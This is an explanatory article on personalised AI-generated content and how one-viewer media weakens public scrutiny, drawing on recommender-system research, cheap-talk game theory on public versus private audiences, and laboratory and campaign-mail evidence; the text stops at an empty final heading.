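# Personalised AI content and the loss of public scrutiny

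## What is content made for one person?

Personalised AI content is text, images, audio or video that a computer system produces to suit a particular viewer or a small group of viewers. It combines two technologies. Recommender systems choose which existing items each user sees in a social media feed or an online shop. Generative models, which learn patterns from large collections of text or images, produce new items. A company that uses both can make an advertisement, picture or article for one person when that person opens an app, and show it to nobody else.

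Media critics have mostly worked on shared content, which many people receive in the same form and can therefore compare and discuss. One-viewer content is content that a system generates for one person and shows only to that person. If a user orders a picture from an AI tool and then posts it publicly, the picture becomes shared content. Public scrutiny is examination and criticism by people other than the intended recipient, such as rivals, journalists, researchers and regulators. Both human creators and providers can face it. A human creator is a person or team that makes content under a name and bears the reputation for it. A provider is the company whose system generates or delivers the content.

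### From broadcast to conversation

Several steps separate a television programme from a private exchange with a chatbot, and at each step fewer outsiders can see what a given viewer sees.

| Step | What differs between viewers | Who else can see the same item |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, newspaper or billboard | Nothing | The whole audience, including rivals and regulators |
| Recommended post | Which existing posts appear, and in what order | Anyone who gets the same recommendation or opens the post's page |
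| Microtargeted ad | Which finished message arrives | Other people in the chosen audience; outsiders only through an archive or a leak |
| Ad assembled from parts | The combination of headline, image, colours and caption | Anyone who happens to get the same combination |
| Item generated per user | The item itself | Nobody, unless the user passes it on; the provider, if it keeps a copy |
| Chatbot conversation | Every reply, which also depends on what the user has just typed | Nobody, unless the user passes it on; the provider, if it keeps a log |

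No two users of a recommended feed get the same sequence of posts, but each post is also shown to other users. Microtargeting narrows the audience much further by using personal data to choose small groups and sending each a different message. It made possible the dark ad, an online ad that only the advertiser, the platform and the people targeted can see. Even so, a microtargeted ad is a finished piece of content shown to more than one person.

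Assembled ads are harder to classify, because the number of versions depends on the number of parts. If an advertiser supplies five headlines, five images, four colour schemes and three captions, there are 300 combinations, and in an audience of a million people each version still reaches about 3,300 of them on average. Ten options in each of seven slots give ten million combinations, more than there are viewers, and most people would see a version that nobody else sees. An ad can therefore become content for one viewer even if no new material is generated.

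In the most private cases, even the provider may be unable to see the content. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that it had launched an incognito mode for its AI assistant, for conversations "that even Meta can't see".

### GeneRec and the feed that makes its own items

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of the idea in *Generative Recommendation*, calling their proposal GeneRec. They argued that an ordinary recommender's catalogue may hold nothing that suits a given user, and that clicks are an inefficient way for users to say what they want. GeneRec adds a generator to the feed. A module called the instructor uses the user's requests, past clicks and viewing times to determine whether to generate anything. If so, an "AI editor" reworks an existing item, for example by recutting a short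 video in another style, or an "AI creator" makes a new one. The item should then pass checks for bias, privacy, safety, accuracy and legality. The user's reaction guides the next round.

An item made by the GeneRec generator can reach users in two ways. It can enter the common catalogue and compete with human-made items for a place in anyone's feed, in which case it is shared content. Or it can go straight to one user, if that user has asked for AI-made material or has repeatedly rejected human-made items. Wang and colleagues warned that an item built from one person's data may reveal that data to others if it circulates widely. They also suggested that a platform might delete AI-made items after viewing, to stop people reusing them out of context. This would protect the viewer but leave critics without a copy to examine.

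GeneRec was a proposal with a feasibility study. The team tried existing tools on a set of short videos and found that the tools could do some of the editing and creation tasks. *Recommendation with Generative Models*, a book-length survey by Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024), describes GeneRec as a system capable of creating personalised videos, which makes it sound more finished than it was.

In industry, "generative recommendation" now usually means using a model that generates the identifier of an existing item rather than new content. In the mechanism *RecoGEM* (2026) describes, each catalogue item has a short code, and the model produces likely codes piece by piece instead of scoring candidate items one at a time. In *PIT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a recommender of this type at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The Generative Recommender that Meta introduced for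 its ads in 2026 also predicts which ad suits each person rather than creating one.

Researchers are also studying how to create new items. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) treats this as a separate direction, covering work on personalised images, reviews and news headlines, and predicts that the boundary between selecting and creating will blur. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) comes closest to the GeneRec idea. It argues that earlier work mostly treated modelling user interests and generating content as separate tasks, and aims to join them in one closed loop for personalised video at industrial scale.

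### How generated content learns from its viewers

The loop has three steps: generate an item, measure the reaction, and update the model so that it produces more of what earned a good reaction. Advertising offers the clearest worked example. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the objective for a system that writes ad text:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\; y \sim G_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathrm{ctr}(y)\big], \qquad \mathrm{ctr}(y) = \frac{\mathrm{click}(y)}{\mathrm{pv}(y)}$$

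Here *x* is the input, *y* is the text that the generator *G* writes from it, and *θ* is the set of adjustable numbers inside the generator. The click-through rate, ctr, is the number of clicks divided by the number of page views. The aim is to find the values of *θ* that produce texts with the most clicks per view on average. A click rate means little without a baseline, so a second version of the formula subtracts the rate for an ad text that a person wrote. The objective has no term for whether the text is true or whether the buyer was later happy with the purchase.

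Meta has run such a system on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on how well ads had performed, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high score. In a large randomised test, advertisers who had this model got higher click-through rates than those who had another model. They also created about three more text variations each, while the number of ads they created did not measurably change.

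Both of these systems learn from totals, which one-viewer content doesn't have. A text with a single viewer has a click rate of either zero or one, which by itself is almost no evidence about the text. A generator of one-viewer content therefore has to pool many people's reactions to many different items, and use data about each viewer as input. It can then learn that a certain kind of appeal works on a certain kind of person, even though no two of those people saw the same words.

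These loops measure user reactions such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, usually called engagement. Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal. Wang and colleagues proposed carrying over click-through rate, viewing time and user retention to measure satisfaction with generated items. These measures are only loosely related to satisfaction. People tend to leave what bores them, but they also click on headlines that turn out to be false and keep watching things they would rather have skipped.

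According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said in January 2026 that Meta's feeds would soon show each person content that helps them improve their lives in the ways they want. The results in Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post from the same month, were mostly increases in use and ad clicks: 7% more views of posts on Facebook, 20% more time spent on Threads and 3.5% more ad clicks. Engagement is close to a direct measure of what the company wants, since its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in July that revenue depends on engaging experiences and on how well Meta turns engagement into money. For users, engagement is only a proxy for whether the content improves their lives. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that in August 2026 the company settled claims over teenagers' mental health for up to about $18.6 billion. The settlement does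 not prove that the apps caused harm, but an increase in time spent on them would not have refuted the claims either.

### What exists in late 2026

Most personalised AI content on the market is per-segment, meaning that the system makes one version for each group and shows it to everyone in that group. An item is per-segment rather than per-person if a second user with the same recorded traits would also get it.

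Ticketmaster's Facebook ads are the best-known case. 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads That Are Directly Personalized* recounts how a reporter saw one showing an AI-made family in blue hats at baseball's World Series. He then looked the company up in Facebook's ad library, a public, searchable archive, and found a whole series built on the same templates and taglines. Carroll's *Online Ads Are About to Get a Lot More Personal* describes the college football versions, which show the same fans with different text and team colours. Everyone the system links to a given college presumably gets the same picture.

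The tools behind such ads are widely used. Over nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, and Meta put the annualised revenue connected with its video generation tools at $10 billion at the end of 2025. Those figures measure adoption and don't show how many versions of an image each advertiser makes. Full automation is still a plan. In remarks that 404 Media quotes from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), held on 29 October, Zuckerberg described advertisers who supply only a business goal and a means of payment. The AI would do the rest, including making video for different people and finding the customers.

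Some agencies claim to have gone further. BBC's *Will AI mean better adverts or 'creepy slop'?* describes work by Cheil UK and a start-up, Spotlight, that infers personality from a person's online activity and adapts an ad's wording, music and colours, aiming to make every ad unique. It is doubtful how much of this counts as content made for one person. Sorting people into introverts and extroverts produces ads for groups, though mimicking someone's own phrasing comes closer to generating an ad for each person. Jacob Teeny, a marketing researcher at Northwestern University, told the BBC that AI already excels at targeting but that personalised ad copy is at an early stage. The business news site Quartz reported that most personalised experiences remain one-off demonstrations, partly because generating them on demand uses so much computing power.

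Meta's "Imagined for you" pictures are a clear example of content made for one viewer on a large platform. Shibu (2024), in *Meta Is Putting AI Images on Your Facebook and Instagram Feeds*, reported that the test began in September 2024 and that users could opt out. According to Platformer's *At Meta Connect, it’s Zuck or nothing*, the system makes images from a user's interests and sometimes from the user's own face, and a swipe produces more. The Dutch technology site Tweakers notes in *Instagram test tonen van AI-afbeeldingen van gebruikers aan henzelf* that only the user can see the posts.

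Beyond that test, the personally generated feed is still only a promise. In October 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that AI-made material was coming to feeds (Hays, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*). In January 2026 he told investors that the apps would "soon" generate personalised content, as quoted in Fortune. In July he was still saying, on the Meta call, that there was "going to be" a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

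Much of the AI material already in feeds is shared content. People make it with AI tools and post it openly, often for money, and 404 Media has reported how Facebook's recommendation system spreads it to strangers. Videos that users publish to Vibes are also shared content. Vibes is a feed of AI-made clips that launched in September 2025, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines AI-Powered System Improvements*. Thousands of people can see such a clip and complain about it, however strange it is.

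Material made for one viewer has grown fastest in AI assistants. Meta's personal agent, launched in September 2026, had 10 million users in the United States and Canada a month later, TheWrap reports. Whatever an assistant writes for its user, such as an answer or a daily news briefing, is by default seen only by that user. *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, a Scientific American opinion piece by the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, predicts whole articles and podcasts made for one person, on the reasoning that generation is now so cheap that reusing an article saves nothing. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the computing costs that Quartz describes.

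### Three conditions for scrutiny

Public scrutiny requires that someone other than the intended recipient sees the item. Nobody else was shown the "Imagined for you" pictures. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* describes a man who found an AI-generated image of himself in his feed, standing in an endless maze of mirrors. When he posted about it on Reddit, others called the story a lie until Meta confirmed it to the reporter. In *Online ads are becoming harder to spot*, Carah, Angus and Hayden (2026) similarly note that regulators and researchers cannot audit discounts and product suggestions that only the recipient sees.

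Critics also have to be able to compare items. The Ticketmaster reporter could work out what the company was varying by comparing versions of the ad, which he could not have done from a single screenshot.

Finally, there has to be an identifiable maker whom exposure can harm. *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* (Miller, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta withdrew an Instagram tool that let users generate images from other people's public accounts, and conceded that it had "missed the mark". Critics knew what the tool did and who owned it. The provider of a picture seen by only one person can also be identified, but a complaint about the picture does the provider little harm as long as no one else can recognise it.

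## Why would a shared audience keep a speaker honest?

A speaker may be more honest when addressing many people together than when addressing them separately, for two reasons. First, the listeners may want different things, so a lie that helps the speaker with some of them hurts the speaker with others. Second, a false statement that many people have heard is more likely to be exposed and damage the speaker's reputation. Economists have modelled the first effect in detail and found that speaking in public does not always make a speaker more honest.

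### Two listeners who want different things

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) sets out the standard model. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make, that nobody can verify and that is not binding. A politician's statement of intent is a typical example.

In the model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in. Two receivers, Q and R, know only how likely each state is. Each receiver chooses between two actions and does best by choosing action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2, so both always want the truth, but the sender may not want them to have it. If Q chooses the action that fits the state, the sender gets *v*₁ in state 1 and *v*₂ in state 2; otherwise the sender gets nothing from Q. The corresponding payoffs from R are *w*₁ and *w*₂. If a payoff is negative, the sender would rather that receiver chose the wrong action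 in that state.

Suppose the sender is alone with Q in state 1, and Q believes whatever the sender says. The truth brings *v*₁ and a lie brings 0, so honesty pays if *v*₁ is at least 0. The same reasoning applies to state 2 and to R. In public, a single statement reaches both receivers, and the sender adds up the two payoffs. Honest talk is therefore possible under these conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
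\text{in private with Q:}\quad & v_1 \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ v_2 \ge 0\\
\text{in private with R:}\quad & w_1 \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ w_2 \ge 0\\
\text{in public:}\quad & v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ v_2 + w_2 \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

If a condition fails, the receivers ignore the sender's claim, because they know the sender's payoffs and can work out that the sender would make the same claim in either state. In this model, then, dishonesty makes listeners lose information but doesn't leave them believing a lie. Real listeners are often less alert, and experimenters have since tested the model on people in the laboratory.

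One of Farrell and Gibbons's examples is a firm that wants a high rating from bond-raters and low wage demands from a union. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when profits are high, the firm gains 3 if the raters believe the truth and loses 1 if the union does. When profits are low, it loses 1 if the raters believe the truth and gains 3 if the union does. An audience that believes a lie brings the firm 0. If the firm spoke only to the raters, it would always claim high profits, and if it spoke only to the union, it would always claim low profits, so neither audience would have any reason to listen. If it has to make one announcement to both, the truth brings 3 − 1 = 2 whether profits are high or low, while a lie brings 0, so both audiences can believe the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

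Opposite temptations cancel out only if the firm's priorities change with the facts. For the firm to be honest in public, a good rating must matter more to it than wage restraint in good years and less in bad ones. If the rating were instead worth 3 and wage restraint 1 whatever the profits, the payoffs would be *v* = (3, −3) and *w* = (−1, 1), and the public sums would be 2 and −2. The firm would tell everyone that it was doing well in good years and bad, so nobody would believe it.

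The table gives an example of each of the five cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish.

| Case | *v* | *w* | Public sums | Where honest talk is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | In private with Q, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | Only in public |
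| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | Only in private with Q |
| No communication | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (6, −2) | Nowhere |

One-sided discipline can arise when a firm speaks to both investors and a rival considering entering its market. The firm would always like to discourage the rival, so the rival has no reason to trust a private warning. But if the firm cares more about raising capital than about deterring the rival, and can talk credibly to investors, the rival can learn something from what the firm tells investors in public.

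### A second listener can also destroy honesty

A letter of recommendation is an example of subversion. Let state 1 be a weak candidate and state 2 a strong one. The writer wants the employer to know the truth, so *v* = (1, 1). The writer would also like a strong candidate to read the praise, but would lose a lot by offending a weak one, so *w* = (−3, 1). If only the employer reads the letter, the writer can be honest. If the candidate reads it too, honesty about a weak candidate brings 1 − 3 = −2, so the writer does better by praising everyone, and the employer learns nothing from the praise. Farrell and Gibbons make the same point about treaty negotiations, where heads of state might only posture if they had to say everything in public. One-viewer content can also have this advantage, since a frank opinion of someone's work may be easier to give if nobody else will read it.

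Even when a speaker could be honest in public, they may prefer not to be. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each would leave if she knew she had lost, but would stay for an even chance. The boss would lose one employee by truthfully announcing the decision, but can keep both by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons conclude that a speaker in this position might refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make meaningless statements in private. A shared audience therefore disciplines only speakers who can't choose a private channel instead, or who would lose something by choosing it.

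The choice between speaking in public and in private can itself be informative, because a careful listener may wonder why someone said in private what they could have said in public. Farrell and Gibbons left this problem open, and McLean took it up in a 2008 master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*. McLean found that a sender with at least three possible states to report can sometimes do better by choosing between public and private according to the state.

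### Partly honest speakers

With only two states, the sender reveals either everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) allows for degrees of honesty. In its main example, the state can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The sender wants each listener to choose an action equal to that number, while each listener wants an action that differs from it by a fixed amount, the listener's bias. A listener with a bias of ½ wants an action ½ higher than the sender does, which tempts the sender to understate the number.

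The simplest informative message says only whether the number is low or high. Call the dividing line *x* and the bias *b*. A listener who hears "low" assumes the middle of the lower range and chooses *x*/2 + *b*. A listener who hears "high" chooses (1 + *x*)/2 + *b*. The message is credible only if a sender who sees exactly *x* has no preference between those two actions, which means that *x* lies halfway between them:

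$$x = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right) + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{1}{2} + 2b$$

With no bias, the line falls in the middle, and the sender can even reveal the exact number. As the bias grows, more states count as "low". At a bias of ¼, the line reaches 1, so every state counts as "low" and the message conveys no information.

In private, each listener's own bias determines what the sender can credibly tell that listener. Goltsman and Pavlov show that speaking to two listeners in public has the same result as speaking to a single listener who has the average of their biases. If the biases are −½ and ½, each is too large for the sender to credibly tell either listener anything in private, but their average is 0, so the sender can tell both the whole truth in public. If the biases are 0 and ½, the average is ¼ and the sender can convey nothing in public, although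 the sender could have told the unbiased listener everything in private.

In between, publicity helps one listener and hurts the other. Biases of 0 and 0.3 have an average of 0.15, which puts the dividing line at 0.8. Both listeners now learn only whether the number is above or below 0.8, whereas in private the biased listener could have learned nothing and the unbiased listener would have learned the exact number. Speaking in public is best for the sender when the listeners' biases are far apart but moderate on average.

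Goltsman and Pavlov also found that a sender can often convey more by combining public and private messages than by using either alone. The public announcement commits the sender, and the private messages add detail for each listener. Tailoring can therefore make a public claim more informative, which is evidence against treating it as harmful in itself.

In the two-state model, a sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest with both in public, because two payoffs of at least 0 cannot add up to less than 0. McLean shows that with three states this still holds for complete honesty but can fail for partial honesty.

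In McLean's example, an organiser seeks sponsors for one of three projects. Sponsor Q likes Project One, accepts Project Two and would obstruct Project Three. Sponsor R likes Three, accepts Two and would obstruct One. The organiser's payoffs from Projects One, Two and Three could be (1, 1, −2) from Q and (−2, 1, 1) from R. In private, the organiser tells Q if the project is One and otherwise stays vague, in which case Q supports it as if it were Two. The organiser does the same with R for Project Three. In public, naming One or Three would gain the organiser 1 from one sponsor but lose 2 from the other. Under certain assumptions about what the sponsors expect when they hear nothing, the organiser can't credibly say anything in public, so neither sponsor learns anything, though each would have in private. McLean calls this mutual subversion.

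### Misleading only as many people as necessary

In the cases so far, private messages have failed because the listeners could see through them. In *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019), a politician uses private messages to win votes that she could not win with public ones. All voters want the same thing, and each will vote for her if he thinks the state is more likely than not to be 1. They initially put the probability of that at 0.4. She knows the true state and can send each voter a private message, for example through targeted ads.

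If she could speak only in public, she would claim that the state was 1 whether or not it was true, so the voters would ignore her, stay at 0.4 and vote against her. In private, she can tell everyone the truth if the state is 1. If it is 0, she can pick a bare majority at random, tell them that it is 1, and tell the rest the truth. In an electorate of 1,001, that means lying to 501 people.

A voter who hears "1" knows that it may be a lie. He also knows that he would be certain to hear it if it were true and would have only about a one in two chance of hearing it if it were false. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability after a piece of evidence, he should now believe

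$$\Pr(\text{state } 1 \mid \text{told "1"}) = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.57$$

This is above one half, so he votes for her. She wins in both states, including the 60% of cases in which informed voters would have rejected her. The plan works in a large electorate whenever the voters' initial belief is above one third. All the voters reason correctly, but those who hear the truth make the lie believable to the others, because nobody knows which group he is in.

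She can do still more if she needs fewer people. Salcedo gives a general formula, in which γ is the share of the audience that she has to persuade and *p* is the listeners' starting belief. The highest belief that she can produce in that share is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\gamma}$$

If the speaker needed only a tenth of the audience, listeners who started at 0.4 would rise to about 0.87, and those who started at 0.1 would rise to slightly above one half. Salcedo applies the idea to a start-up seeking backers on a crowdfunding site, where the founder can approach many people and needs money from only some of them.

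The plan depends on voters not comparing their messages. A "0" message goes out only if the state is 0, so a misled voter who met one person who had received it would know that he had been deceived. If he asked five others at random, the chance that the speaker had lied to all five would be about 1 in 32. If she had to send everyone the same message, comparing messages would reveal nothing, but voters would also have no reason to believe her.

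Salcedo's result also assumes that the politician doesn't care about votes beyond the majority. She could aim for a safety margin, since with a starting belief of 0.4 she can mislead almost two thirds of the voters before "1" loses its effect. But if she valued every additional vote, she would have no reason to tell anyone the truth, and voters who knew this would ignore her again.

*Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies a vote in which this kind of temptation is always present. A chairperson proposes a project that needs a certain number of approvals, and each voter has a small chance of voting at random, so one more supporter always improves the project's prospects a little. The chairperson will therefore send every voter whichever message is most persuasive, which means the private messages carry no information beyond the fact of the proposal. Du and colleagues prove that whatever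 the chairperson can achieve with private messages, they can also achieve with public ones.

In the model, public messages can be strictly better for the chairperson only if two of the voters are "conflicting allies". Each would support the project in some of the situations the chairperson likes, but the two would never support it in the same situation. The chairperson gains one ally's trust by publicly taking that ally's side.

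This does not refute Salcedo, because the chairperson's interests depend on the state, unlike the politician's. But it suggests that private deception of a bare majority is fragile when the speaker cannot be sure how people will vote. Du and colleagues also point to an earlier voting model by Chan and co-authors, in which private messages are better for the sender. Unlike the chairperson, that sender can commit in advance to a rule for what to say in each state.

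### When every listener faces the same lie

A shared audience does not keep a speaker honest if the speaker gains by misleading every listener in the same direction. Suppose a seller knows whether a food supplement works. Each viewer wants to buy it only if it works, but the seller wants everyone to buy it regardless. If it does not work, the seller loses one sale per viewer by telling the truth, so a larger audience makes lying more profitable.

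Goltsman and Pavlov reach the same conclusion in a different way. If two listeners have identical biases, the average bias equals each listener's own, so public and private talk work equally well. If both biases are ½, neither public nor private talk conveys any information.

In these models, adding a listener can keep a speaker honest if the speaker cares about that listener's reaction and the listener would punish a lie that the original audience rewards. One such listener may not be enough. McLean describes an incumbent politician who would otherwise always tell voters what they want to hear, and who stays honest only because both foreign investors and the European Union are also listening. If a false claim gained the politician 3 points with voters and lost 2 with each of the other audiences, one of those audiences alone would not deter the claim, but the combined loss of 4 would.

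Much commercial content has no such outsider in its audience. An advertiser wants every viewer to buy, and a provider that earns money from viewing time gains whenever any viewer overrates the next item. In these cases, only the consequences of lying can keep the speaker honest.

### Reputation

Farrell and Gibbons deliberately left reputation out of their model. They note that it might lead a sender to tell the truth against his short-term interest. The basic calculation is simple. A lie is worth telling if the gain, *G*, is larger than the chance of exposure, *p*, times the loss when exposed, *L*:

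$$G > p \times L$$

If a false advertisement brings in $100,000 and exposure would cost the advertiser $1 million in future sales, the lie pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. This deterrent works if some listeners can discover the lie and others will hear about it, even if the listeners' interests don't conflict.

A shared audience makes a speaker's false claims more likely to be exposed. Suppose each viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing a false claim and complaining about it. That is the chance of any complaint if only one person sees the claim, but if a million people see it, at least one complaint is practically certain.

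A given number of complaints is stronger evidence when they are all about the same item. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that a million people see one false item and one in 10,000 complains. A journalist or regulator then has 100 complaints about the same words and pictures. If each person instead sees a different item, and all the items are equally misleading, there are still 100 complaints, but each is about a different item. Any one of them could be a misunderstanding or an isolated error, and no second person can confirm it.

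In the same illustration, suppose each misled viewer is worth 10 cents to the advertiser, or $100,000 in all. If 100 matching complaints lead to exposure and a loss of $1 million, the lie is unprofitable. If 100 unrelated complaints each end with a $50 refund, the advertiser pays $5,000 and keeps $95,000. The harm to viewers and the number of complaints are the same in both cases, but only in the first does anyone connect the complaints. Someone who collected all 100 in the second case and saw that they concerned the same false claim in different words could still make the advertiser bear most of the $1 million loss.

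This can happen even when many viewers see the same content. An advertiser who spread the million viewers evenly over 300 versions of an ad would get about one complaint for every three versions.

Reputation can also keep a speaker honest in private, if the listener eventually finds out the truth and will deal with the speaker again. McLean assumes that the writer of a confidential reference is honest with the employer partly for this reason. Similarly, someone who catches an AI assistant in a false answer may stop using it. But listeners may not notice that an answer was false. A person who takes a useless supplement on an assistant's advice and recovers from a cold may credit the supplement.

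A shared audience can help keep a speaker honest because it may include people who can recognise a false claim. If one viewer in 100,000 is a pharmacist who can do so, a million viewers include ten of them, and an objection from one can warn all the other viewers. When each viewer gets a different item, the audience still includes ten pharmacists, but each can correct only the item he or she saw.

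The reputational damage from an exposed lie depends on who bears it. For a human creator, the damage carries over to everything he or she publishes afterwards. When a system generates the content, it is less clear whether the provider's reputation can replace the creator's. Concern for reputation can also discourage accurate statements, because audiences punish those they find unwelcome. A speaker may therefore avoid them as carefully as false ones.

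## Do people behave differently when outsiders can see the message?

People do behave differently in laboratory experiments, where adding a listener changes how often they tell the truth. Evidence from politics mostly supports the same conclusion but is weaker. When a campaign moves a message from television to the mailbox, it changes the audience and the medium as well as what outsiders can see, so it is hard to tell which of the three affected behaviour.

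### Truth-telling with one listener and with two

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the Farrell and Gibbons model, in which a second listener can make honest talk possible or impossible. They recruited 48 Princeton students for four sessions of 12. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails" and was free to lie. Points represented the model's payoffs, and all the players could see where their interests conflicted.

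The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, three rounds of each of six games. They then played 20 rounds in groups of three, in which the sender had to give both receivers the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the pair games, so Battaglini and Makarov could compare how senders behaved with each receiver alone and with both together. The computer formed new, anonymous groups for every round, so senders had no reputation to protect.

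In the mutual-discipline game, for example, a sender who saw heads gained 10 points if receiver Q believed a lie and 20 points if receiver R believed the truth. If the coin showed tails, the incentives were reversed. When both receivers heard the message, the sender earned 30 points in total if both believed a truthful message and 20 if both believed a lie, a difference worth 40 cents.

The table shows how often senders told the truth, with the theory's prediction in brackets. A prediction of 50% means the message should reveal nothing about the coin.

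| Game | Alone with Q | Alone with R | Both listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% (100%) | 96% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| One-sided discipline | 96% (100%) | 72% (50%) | 92% (100%) |
| Mutual discipline | 43% (50%) | 63% (50%) | 94% (100%) |
| Subversion | 97% (100%) | 72% (50%) | 80% (50%) |
| No communication | 72% (50%) | 63% (50%) | 56% (50%) |

The largest change came in the mutual-discipline game, where senders told the truth 43% of the time to Q alone, 63% to R alone, and 94% when both were listening. In the subversion game, where the second listener gives the sender a reason to lie, truth-telling fell from 97% with Q alone to 80% with both.

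Battaglini and Makarov compared each three-person game with the two pair games it combined, and the senders' behaviour agreed with the theory in all ten comparisons. In four of them the theory predicts a change, and the senders changed significantly in the right direction. The other six are weaker evidence, because the theory predicts no change and agreement means only that the test found no significant difference. With just 64 or 72 messages per game, the test could miss quite a large one. Truth-telling was 16 percentage points lower in the no-communication game than with Q alone, and this still counted as no change.

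The theory also predicted the direction of the changes better than their size. It predicted that senders in the subversion game would tell the truth half the time, but they told it 80% of the time. Many students seem to have disliked lying, even to strangers who could not punish them.

Receivers followed the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. The most striking exception was the one-sided discipline game, where R should have trusted the shared message because the sender had a stake in being honest with Q. Q's presence did make senders more honest, and the shared message was true 92% of the time. Yet R acted on it only 17% of the time, compared with 56% when alone with the same kind of sender. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that R looked only at his own conflict with the sender and ignored Q. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a player who ignored Q would have trusted the message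 about as often as when alone with the sender.

Receivers made fewer such mistakes in later rounds, especially in games where their own conflict with the sender poorly reflected the conflict in the game as a whole. All the students played the pair games first, so they had more experience by the time they played with two listeners. But practice alone is unlikely to explain the increase in honesty, since Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning in the pair games.

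In another laboratory test of the model, *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013), public communication also disciplined senders, but the effect was "much weaker than predicted by the theory".

### Campaign mail and television in 2004

Election candidates have more at stake than the students, who were playing for small sums of money. *The Persuadable Voter* (Hillygus and Shields, 2008) compares campaign mail with television ads in the 2004 US presidential race between George W. Bush and John Kerry. A random sample of Americans logged the campaign mail they received (Hersh and Schaffner, *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, 2011).

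The mail came from the last three weeks of the campaign and covered about 75 issues, according to Harvard Gazette's *Candidates emphasize hot-button issues*. Hillygus and Shields were mainly interested in wedge issues, which divide a party's own supporters. Stem cell research was one, because many Republicans supported it against their party's position. According to a review of the book on the political science site Good Authority, wedge issues were almost entirely absent from media aimed at the general public but more prominent in direct mail. Independents and weak supporters of a party were the most likely to get mail about them.

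Hillygus told the Harvard Gazette that candidates often take positions in the mail that they would never express on television, where the broad audience forces them to be careful. Shields gave an older example in the University of Arkansas' *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*. In 1972, Richard Nixon's campaign appealed to white Southerners by opposing the busing of pupils to desegregate schools, but because campaigns were still mostly national, he had to deliver similar messages in Michigan. By 2004, the Republicans had divided Michigan's likely voters into dozens of segments, including "terrorism and health care Democrats". Hillygus and Shields found that the campaign told different segments that an issue they cared about was a top priority for Bush. Someone who read only one of these letters could not tell how many other priorities the campaign had announced.

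Candidates may have written about wedge issues in the mail for reasons other than its low visibility to outsiders. A letter has room for more detail than a television spot, and the campaigns chose recipients who were likely to care about the issue, so they might have sent the same letters to the same people even if the letters had been public. Any recipient could also pass a letter to a journalist or a rival, so the mail was not completely hidden.

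A divisive message is not necessarily dishonest. The Good Authority reviewer credits the candidates with taking positions on real issues instead of making vague promises. If the reviewer is right, the smaller audience may have made some of them more candid. Hillygus and Shields measured which subjects candidates raised, so their comparison cannot show whether the claims in the mail were less accurate than those on television.

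### Do outsiders punish a message meant for someone else?

Hiding an appeal makes sense only if other people would object to it. In October 2010, Hersh and Schaffner tested this by asking 2,500 Americans about a fictional congressional candidate named Williams. They randomly varied his party (Democrat or Republican) and the group he promised to work hard for (the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives). Respondents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for him.

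Support for Williams was close to the middle of the scale when he promised to work for the middle class, which most Americans say they belong to. It fell to about 30 for most of the narrower appeals. The exception was the appeal to religious conservatives, where his support averaged 40.5 when he was described as a Republican and 23.4 when he was described as a Democrat. People outside the group he promised to help generally rated him lower for the promise, and most of the narrower appeals did little to raise his support within the group.

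So a candidate has a reason to keep a narrow appeal away from outsiders, although in this experiment making one would usually have gained him little. The respondents knew almost nothing about Williams except his party and one promise, so the promise probably counted for more than it would in a real campaign. About a third answered "not sure", and Hersh and Schaffner left those answers out.

### Facebook ads that were less negative

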